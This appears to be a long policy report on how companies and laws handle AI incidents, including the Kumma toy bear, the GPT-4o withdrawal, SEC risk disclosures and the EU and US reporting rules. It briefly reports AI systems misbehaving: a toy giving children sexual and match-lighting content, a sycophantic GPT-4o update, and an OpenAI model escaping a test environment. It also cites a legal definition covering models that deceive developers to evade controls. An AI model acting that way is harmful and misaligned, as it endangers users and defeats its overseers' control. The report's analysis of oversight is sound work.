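News summaries returned on 22 July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that users who select them see a red warning that summarisation may change a headline's meaning. Apple had also put AI summaries in italics, according to 9to5Mac. Both changes alert users that the summaries can be wrong, but neither is evidence that they have become more accurate. Reporters Without Borders had demanded "zero risk" of false headlines before the feature returned, which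 is too strict, since human editors make mistakes too. Apple could reasonably have published an error rate on real news alerts before bringing it back.

### The teddy bear and its supplier

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear sold by the Singapore toy maker FoloToy, was one of four AI toys that the US consumer group PIRG bought for its annual safety report. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published on 13 November, reports that one toy discussed explicit sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not brought up. *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker* (Landymore) identifies the toy as Kumma and describes it explaining to a supposed child how to light a match. The testers were adults, so PIRG found the hazard before any known injury.

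OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models the next day, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products. In its own announcement, FoloToy says it paused sales as soon as it knew of the problem, and it does not mention the suspension.

Halting sales protects only families who have not yet bought the toy. If the toy depends on a rented model, the model's supplier can also protect families who already have the toy by closing the toy maker's account. The toy then loses access to the model, even if parents never see a recall notice or send anything back.

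OpenAI could withdraw only its own model. FoloToy let customers choose which AI model ran the bear, including one from the French company Mistral. Landymore reports that the sexual conversations came from tests with GPT-4o, while the advice on finding knives, pills and matches came from tests with Mistral's model. A bear cut off from GPT-4o could therefore still have used Mistral's model to explain how to light a match.

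FoloToy restarted sales on 24 November, ten days after suspending them, following what it called a "full week of rigorous review". It also introduced stricter safety rules through its cloud system, which could apply them to bears already in people's homes.

Accounts differ on which model the bear then used. Landymore found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found that the site still named GPT-4o, and eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that it named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that in March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the ban remained in force. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have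 opened a new account under another name.

When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. This retest is better evidence of improvement than FoloToy's description of its own audit, although a child could raise many topics that PIRG did not test.

### How many customers can a supplier watch?

OpenAI acted as the regulator in this case. It had written the rule against exposing minors to sexual content, decided that FoloToy had broken it, and imposed a penalty within a day. Public authorities moved more slowly. In March 2026, US senators were still pressing for an investigation of AI toys, in a letter published by Senator Duckworth's office (2026).

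A private regulator can be fast because it needs no hearing, but it also owes the public little explanation. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, and months later parents still could not tell whether the ban was working. OpenAI also has less to lose by cutting off a small toy maker than a large customer. It announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in 2025, and Landymore asks whether it would treat Mattel the same way. A small firm can expect quicker punishment than a large one for the same fault, so children may be better protected from small firms' toys than from Mattel's.

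The suspension also depended on PIRG choosing to buy this particular bear. PIRG later counted more than 20 toys said to run on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also found at least five more said to use Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers from using it in products for minors.

PIRG also signed up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each.

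OpenAI told PIRG that it uses classifiers, programs that automatically flag harmful content, to protect minors. Classifiers can check far more conversations than people can, but what they should flag depends on who is likely to be listening. Instructions for lighting a match are harmless in a camping app but dangerous in a toy for a three-year-old, so a supplier that never asks what its customers are building cannot easily apply the right standard.

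Manually reviewing every customer would be expensive. If Google spent 15 minutes a year on each of the nine million developers who use its models, it would need about 1,250 full-time employees. But if one developer in a thousand were making a product for children, and Google knew which ones, about 40 full-time employees would be enough to give each product one person-day of testing a year.

Suppliers should therefore ask every new customer whether its product is for children. Some would lie, but the supplier could then close their accounts for lying, without waiting for a harmful conversation. Honest developers would learn which safeguards they must add, which might have helped the Tokyo developer whose chat app undressed people in photos.

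### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could reverse the April update because the faulty model ran on servers it controlled. With an open model, "you can't roll these things back", as the commentator Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute.

Runway published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of links to web images behind the model's training data, included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that distributors stop offering versions of the model without added safeguards where they could. Runway removed its download page from Hugging Face in August 2024 without publicly giving a reason. By then many people had their own copies, and others were offering the same weights on Hugging Face.

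Removing a popular download page still makes a model harder for casual users to find. The maker can also publish a corrected version, but this doesn't stop people from using the old one to make images that the new one refuses to make. Makers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on testing before release to catch problems that OpenAI can fix in ChatGPT with a rollback.

Open weights also limit a supplier's power over its customers. PIRG suggested that FoloToy might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which would explain how the toy maker could offer OpenAI technology during the ban. If so, OpenAI could close FoloToy's account without affecting the bear.

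### Why a company may delay an easy rollback

OpenAI had a commercial reason to reverse the April update because so many users disliked it. A company finds it much harder to withdraw a model that people like.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it presented as safer. Users quickly complained that the new model was colder, and many protested the loss of the old one. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. It also made GPT-5.1 more conversational and let users choose among eight personalities.

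OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product upgrade, so the protests are only indirect evidence of what would happen in a safety recall. They show that attached users can get a company to reverse a withdrawal, even one that is technically simple. Some of these users had come to rely on GPT-4o for companionship, and losing it overnight could cause distress. But the people most attached to a flattering model may also include those it harms most. A company should therefore give users notice and help them change models, without treating the number of protests as a measure of the model's safety.

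Business customers have a different reason to resist. The ten-person company writes its instructions and filters to suit one model's behavior and must retest them when that model changes. Suppliers often keep older models available for this reason. FoloToy's bear still used GPT-4o by default in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI's safer default in ChatGPT had not helped the children using the toy.

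A sudden withdrawal can be costly for such customers. Anuma's *Fable 5 is back. The gate stayed*, a vendor's blog post, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June 2026 and returned on 1 July, after export controls were lifted. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 alone would have had to find a replacement at once or close for 19 days. Customers who kept a second model ready would reduce this risk, and a supplier could more easily withdraw a faulty model without harming them.

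Lost revenue probably mattered most to FoloToy, which had stopped selling its whole range just before the holiday season and resumed after a week's audit. It explains Apple's delay less well, since few people would choose a different phone because the iPhone lacked news summaries. But Apple had centred its advertising for the latest iPhones on its new AI features, and withdrawing one so soon was embarrassing.

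The table counts the decision from the first step that removed or reduced the fault, so Apple's promise of a label does not count.

| Case | Release to first public report | Report to decision | Decision to full effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Within about 3 days | Within the same 3 days | About 2 days | The previous version returned, with a milder form of the fault |
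| Apple's news summaries | Under 4 weeks | 8 weeks | About a week and a half to the public update, then longer for phones whose owners delayed installing it | The feature returned to testers after 6 months, with a warning |
| FoloToy's teddy bear | Unclear; the bear was on sale before PIRG tested it | 1 day | Unclear for bears already in homes | Sales resumed 10 days after the suspension |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14 months | 8 months | Never complete | Copies stayed in circulation |

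## What companies disclose about AI incidents

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and admitted in one that it had overruled testers who had doubts. Few companies explain a failure that fully. But companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about their main risks, so researchers can compare those warnings with later incidents.

### What listed companies must tell investors

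A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must describe its material risks in its annual report. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by describing the misuse of user data as a possible risk when it had already happened.

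Whether an incident is material depends on the size of the company. Google Cloud alone takes in $10 million about every 43 minutes, so shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, would hardly notice a $10 million lawsuit over a wrong painkiller dose. The same lawsuit could bankrupt the ten-person company with the health app. It would clearly matter to that company's investors, but small private firms don't normally file public reports with the SEC. The rule therefore applies mostly to companies for which a single incident is least likely to be material.

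People disagree about whether companies should disclose only risks to investors. Supporters of this approach, called financial materiality, argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to disclose serious harm to others even if it never costs the company money. *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, tests the first argument by checking which AI harms companies had warned investors about.

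### How the study matched incidents to filings

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had made or used an AI system involved in at least one incident. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to assign each incident to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or false information. They also used it to find the passages about AI in the filings and assign them to the same types.

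For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk in the filing in force when the incident began. They then checked whether the company named it in its next annual or quarterly report, or reported the incident itself in one of the shorter filings companies make between those reports. They could do this for 1,901 incidents, which fall into four categories:

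| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before the incident** | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident counts as covered because Alphabet warned of "harmful content" in its filings before and after it. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. That incident counts as missed because Alphabet did not mention that kind of harm in either filing.

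"Covered" is a generous label for an incident that a company's disclosures address only in general terms. In its annual report for 2023, Alphabet told investors that its AI work might create risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination and several other issues. A wrong painkiller dose in an AI Overview would probably count as covered by the word "inaccuracies", even though readers could not learn from that sentence that Google's AI answers medical questions.

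### Which harms companies left out

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 4 of the 169 incidents (2%) involving harms to society, such as mass disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and the concentration of power.

This fits the idea that companies disclose harm when it can cost them money. An injured driver can sue over a crash, but individual readers rarely have a legal claim when a country's news media is damaged. When companies did disclose the type of risk behind a safety failure, they usually mentioned only the risk to themselves from lawsuits, lost sales or damage to their reputation. The researchers observed disclosures, not costs, so they cannot rule out that some of the undisclosed harms were also expensive.

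Disclosure has improved a lot since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Most companies do not seem to have begun disclosing AI risks because of their own incidents. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Most companies added their warnings at about the same time, with more than 25% of the additions made in the first quarter of 2024.

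It also mattered whether a company had made the AI system or was only using it:

| The company's role in the incident | Share of incidents whose type of risk it had already disclosed |
|---|---|
| Provider only | 58% |
| Provider and deployer | 38% |
| Deployer only | 24% |

Companies that only deploy AI may rely on general warnings about faulty products, and their suppliers can change a system without telling them. But "provider only" also covers companies whose systems people use privately, because the study doesn't treat private users as deployers. When a student uses Gemini at home, for example, the study counts Google as "provider only". Tesla's warnings about crashes also raise the 58% figure if most of the cars belonged to private drivers, as seems likely. The table is therefore weak evidence about how a model supplier compares with an app company.

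### What Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft disclosed

Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. The gap between technical failures and harms to society was similar at three of the large platforms.

| Company | System failures disclosed beforehand | Harms to society disclosed beforehand | Incidents of a new type disclosed only afterwards |
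|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 66% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 61% | 4% | 6% |
| Microsoft | 60% | 0% | 19% |

The last column covers only incidents involving a type of risk the company had not previously disclosed. Microsoft had the highest rate of adding the missing type of risk to its disclosures, but did so after fewer than one in five of these incidents.

Size alone does not make a company disclose more. Amazon disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, possibly because each incident was too small to matter to investors in such a large company.

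Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In another 23 cases, they revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Warnings in annual reports are therefore a poor way to find out that an incident has occurred.

In a January 2026 filing, Meta warned that AI agents could bring new security risks. In April, attackers used its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including those of well-known people. In its next quarterly report, on 30 April, Meta changed its statement that its AI work "may introduce" risks to say that it had introduced them, but did not mention the takeovers. The attacks had started only 13 days earlier, so Meta may not yet have known how serious they were.

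### How reliable are these results?

The method's main weakness is that it matches types of risk rather than the actual text. In a test, two AI models compared 94 covered incidents with the matching passages. Each found that the passage described the harm in 89 cases, though almost half of these passages were general statements about the company's AI. Requiring a closer match would therefore increase the share of incidents that companies missed.

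The share of incidents that companies missed falls if the matching is looser. With the 24 types combined into seven broad groups, companies still missed 42% of incidents. When any warning about any AI harm counted, they missed 26%. Looser matching also narrows the gap between technical failures and harms to society. Companies missed 33% of technical failures and 98% of harms to society under the stricter match, but 20% and 33% under the looser one. The finding that companies almost never disclose harms to society therefore depends on treating, say, damage to the news media as different from an inaccurate chatbot answer. The distinction is reasonable because a company can fix a chatbot's answer without helping a news site that has lost its readers.

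The researchers also tested whether companies with many warnings might match incidents by luck. They shuffled the types of risk 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29% of harms to society in advance, far more than the 1% the researchers found. The results changed little when they used different dates for the incidents or counted suppliers of components such as AI models.

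The AI model's labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, which reduces the concern about relying on a model to label the incidents. A company that didn't disclose an incident didn't necessarily break the law, because it may reasonably have judged the risk immaterial.

The study's most important limit is that it covers only companies registered with the SEC, and about three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no such company. OpenAI alone had more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but the researchers could not check its disclosures because the company was private.

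### AI-first companies are starting to file

This gap is closing for the largest AI-first companies. Anthropic (2026) filed its public registration statement on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker xAI. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its paperwork confidentially in June. This lets SEC staff review it before the public can read it. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reported in late October that people expected OpenAI to list its shares in 2027.

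Parekh counted 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing, but a longer list is not necessarily more candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic mentioned the danger of AI to human survival only briefly and mostly treated its models' misbehaviour as an ordinary business problem. This is one reader's judgement, but it fits the study's evidence that companies write these documents for investors. A better test of candour will be whether Anthropic reports particular incidents once it files regularly.

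Stock market listings will add little information about small entrants. Character.AI and FoloToy, for example, were private companies when their chatbots made the news. If OpenAI joins Anthropic on the stock market, most of the largest model makers in the United States will have to describe their AI risks to investors, but most companies that pay to use their models will not.

### What the world's largest companies admit

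In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched company websites, sustainability reports and AI policies as well as SEC filings. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. For each company, they looked for any public statement recognising one of the same 24 types of AI risk.

Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. These figures imply that about 35% of companies ranked 101 to 1,000 acknowledged any risk, compared with 68% of the top 100. Larger companies seem to disclose more, probably in part because more of them develop AI. Companies that develop general-purpose models acknowledged an average of about eight risks each, compared with about three for the top 100 as a whole.

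Saeri and colleagues compared the companies' statements with an earlier survey of 272 AI risk experts and found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that an AI system might act against its users' or designers' goals. Company lawyers are familiar with discrimination claims, and the law already covers them, which may explain part of the difference.

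A company can also manage a risk well without writing about it. Saeri and colleagues tried to find out what companies were doing about each risk, and 71 of the top 100 described some safety measure. But few gave enough detail to tell which risk a measure was meant to reduce. The study also leaves out private companies, so it cannot show how OpenAI or a small startup compares.

More specific disclosure can change what companies do. According to research cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of UK companies that had to publish their emissions and then cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. In both cases, outsiders could compare the disclosures from year to year, which they cannot do with a general statement that AI may produce inaccuracies.

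### Where outsiders can report a fault

Companies also depend on outsiders to report faults the companies have missed. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle such reports. They looked for published rules, an email address for security problems, or a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults.

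Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had no public way to report a security fault, and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned such problems and 8% had no reporting channel. Among data science companies, 68% had no channel. They think many AI companies lack one because they are young and put growth ahead of security.

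Even a company with a good channel may reject the reports that matter most to users.

| Type of fault | Policies that accept reports | Policies that reject them |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| False answers | 1 | 6 |

Someone who found the wrong painkiller dose would therefore have trouble reporting it through most of the channels that mention false answers. The companies have some good reasons for this. A security team can close a hole that exposes customer data, but it cannot eliminate a model's mistakes, and paying for every wrong answer would attract many trivial reports. Google rejects many reports about getting round safety rules because the effect is limited to the user's own session, but a false medical answer can kill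 a user even if it appears only in that user's session.

A separate channel for reporting harmful answers would solve much of this problem. Google already has one for abuse of its products, and Anthropic asks for reports about the safety of its models. A small company could start with an email address that someone reads every day. It should also promise not to sue people who test its product in good faith. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered testers some such legal protection, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI.

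The study covers written policies, so it cannot show whether anyone answers the reports, but the faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in apps built with Lovable offer some evidence.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft lets companies mark emails as confidential and block Copilot, its workplace assistant, from using them. In January 2026, this protection failed for some emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot summarised them.

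Customers first reported the Copilot bug on 21 January, according to a specialist's account reposted by Telkom University as *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. Microsoft dated its advisory 3 February, 13 days later. It publishes such advisories mainly for customers' IT administrators. The wider public learned of the bug after the news site BleepingComputer saw the alert and reported it, according to beSpacific's *Microsoft Says Bug Causes Copilot To Summarize Confidential Emails*. Microsoft then fixed the bug by changing the service's configuration, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*.

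Microsoft said in a statement quoted by WFMD, a US radio station, that Copilot could return content from confidential emails the user had written. If so, most people saw only summaries of their own messages, which is much less serious than strangers seeing those messages. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message may include the whole earlier conversation, so Copilot probably also processed other people's words.

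Microsoft did not disclose when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed, according to TechInformed, which examined public copies of the incident notices. A law firm or hospital would need the start date to work out which confidential emails Copilot might have used. Microsoft may have privately given individual customers more detail.

This fault was hard for outsiders to measure. A specialist with a Microsoft account could set up the same protection and test it, but only Microsoft could count the affected customers. An ordinary employee would probably not have noticed the fault, because a summary of a confidential email looks like any other summary.

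An incident like this could still count as covered by Microsoft's general warnings to investors, which have listed privacy among the company's AI risks since August 2018. An administrator who read those warnings would have known such a fault was possible, but not to check Copilot on 21 January.

### Apps built with Lovable

Lovable is a Swedish startup whose software lets people without technical training create apps by describing them in ordinary language. In May 2025, an employee of its competitor Replit and a colleague checked 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's website. According to Semafor's *the hottest new vibe coding startup lovable is a sitting duck*, they found that 170 of the apps, about 10%, let anyone see information about their users, including names, email addresses and financial information.

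The researchers noticed the problem in one app and then looked for it in others (Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*). According to their report, Lovable had known about it for months. Replit had an obvious interest in making a competitor look unsafe, so the account of Lovable's response calls for some caution. The count of exposed apps is more reliable, because others could repeat the test. The count covers only apps that Lovable chose to feature, so the rate among all its apps could be higher or lower.

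Lovable handled a later report poorly. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 security faults in a teaching app that Lovable hosted and promoted. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan told Lovable's support team, which closed the case without replying, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. A published reporting policy would have helped Khan only if someone at Lovable had read his message and contacted the app's owner.

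Lovable's problem was also harder to fix than Microsoft's. Microsoft could correct Copilot for all its customers at once, while many Lovable apps belonged to people who did not know how to secure them. Lovable could improve the tool and warn those people, but changing a customer's app without asking might break it. A startup in this position should make new apps private by default, so that a customer has to act deliberately before exposing anyone's data.

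The problem went beyond one company. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Lovable, Replit and two similar tools. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the customer changed the setting. A Replit employee had exposed the fault at Lovable a year earlier.

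Customers noticed the Copilot fault, and a competitor found the one at Lovable. In both cases, the people whose information was at risk had to rely on others to discover the fault, especially the apps' users, many of whom had probably never heard of Lovable.

### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

The OECD's incident monitor has a single entry for the Red Access discovery, *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), which covers more than 5,000 apps built with tools from several companies. A single false answer from Google's search engine could also produce one entry. Counting entries therefore gives very little information about how many people each incident harmed.

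The OECD builds its AI incidents monitor from news reports, which cover famous companies more because more readers use their products. A story about a fault at Google can also lead people to look for similar faults there, which produces more stories.

Coverage can also arrive late. In the records used in *Whose Risks Count?* that show both dates, the typical gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 485 days. A new company can therefore look safe for a year or more because nobody has recorded its failures yet.

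In the study's largest group of incidents, 3,828 of the 9,001, people used AI for purposes such as fraud or cyberattacks. The records for 1,706 of these did not identify any company that had made or deployed the system. If a fraudster uses a little-known voice-cloning app, the incident may not be counted in that app's total, whereas a scam with ChatGPT is easy to attribute to OpenAI.

From 2024 to 2026, the study matched 165 disclosed system failures to Alphabet and 21 to Microsoft. The two companies have different products and audiences, so the difference does not mean that Alphabet's AI is eight times as dangerous. Even a perfect count would need to be adjusted for how much people use each product. The figures also exclude types of failure that the companies had not disclosed, so a company with broader warnings would have a higher total.

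Adjusting for use is harder than it sounds. Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini each had 100 recorded incidents in a month, and use the audience estimates from Sensor Tower and Graphite:

| Measure of use | ChatGPT's use relative to Gemini's | Gemini's incident rate relative to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| Sessions | More than 8 times | More than 8 times |

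Both rows use the same incidents, but Gemini looks slightly worse by one measure and much worse by the other. An incident count for Google would probably also include errors in AI Overviews, but neither measure counts the people who read them.

A fair comparison would look at the same kind of harm, measure use in the same way, and require a similar effort to find failures at each company. For example, Google and the ten-person company could each publish how many questions about medicine doses their products had answered, and let independent pharmacists check a random sample of the answers. Both companies already record the number of questions or could easily start.

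## Laws whose duties grow with company size

Some laws require companies to assess the risks of their AI products or to report serious incidents, but none requires Google or the ten-person company to publish how often its AI gives a wrong medicine dose. The heaviest duties usually start at a threshold of users, computing power or revenue.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
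|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force; applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Makers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train | In force |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Companies of any size, with simpler paperwork and lower fines for smaller ones | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
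| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of any size | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Both thresholds are measured in operations, the individual calculations performed during training, and California's is ten times as high as the EU's.

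### Platforms and search engines with 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU in an average month, about a tenth of the population. Google Search has had to follow them since 2023. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

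Companies declare their own user numbers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function. The games platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, was only 1.6 million above the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. A service can also lose its designation. The Commission ended that of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later.

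A designated company must assess at least once a year how its service could harm public health, children, elections or basic rights, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also have a separate compliance function and a yearly independent audit, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. Approved researchers can request data, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

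The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. A teenager who confides suicidal thoughts to it may never trigger one. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, an argument Vergnolle made about Grok and X. The Commission should accept it because people search and chat in the same window and can't be expected to know which rules protect them.

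The Act sets no deadline for reporting individual AI incidents, and the yearly risk assessments are slow to become public. The first designated platforms had to assess their risks by August 2023 but published the results only in November 2024, after their audits. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first report would appear around April 2028.

### Powerful models and high-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. Under Article 55, the maker must test the model, protect it against theft and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets the deadlines for these reports at 2 days for a serious disruption of critical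 infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident. It includes any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to one person's health, so a malfunction that puts one person in hospital can qualify.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. A tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk whether Google or a twelve-person firm makes it. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authorities of the country where it happened, or up to 10 days if someone died.

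These deadlines apply to almost nothing yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus also makes compliance cheaper for smaller firms. They can use a short form for their technical documentation, and small and medium-sized firms can simplify parts of their quality management. Some of this relief also applies to "small mid-caps", a new category that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

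Fines also depend on company size. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine for most breaches |
|---|---|
| €10 billion (frontier lab) | €300 million |
| €150 million (small mid-cap) | €4.5 million; €15 million before the Omnibus |
| €2 million (twelve-person firm) | €60,000 |

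The relief does not change the reporting deadlines, but a company's size and structure affect who receives the report. The AI Office alone supervises AI built into a designated platform or search engine, and most systems built by the company that made the underlying model. Those providers will send their high-risk incident reports to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority. A small firm that uses another company's model will report directly to the national authority.

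### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

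Revenue thresholds can be arbitrary. A California Assembly committee proposed $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and the final law set the threshold at $500 million. The higher threshold exempts a developer with revenue of $300 million from the heavier duties, though its models can do just as much.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York originally defined a large developer by computing power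 but later amended the definition to use revenue, which brought its law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model gave the wrong dose for a painkiller, the resulting deaths would not qualify, even if there were a thousand of them.

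Some dangerous behaviour by models may not have to be reported either. If a model escapes a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report the escape only if it meets two conditions. The model must have deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and it must have clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

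California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. New York's law doesn't give private individuals a right to sue either, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

The federal government has tried to limit such laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order can't override a state law without action by Congress or a court. New York's new office can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according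 to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Developers would then not have to file twice, but New York might learn of an incident after its own 72-hour deadline.

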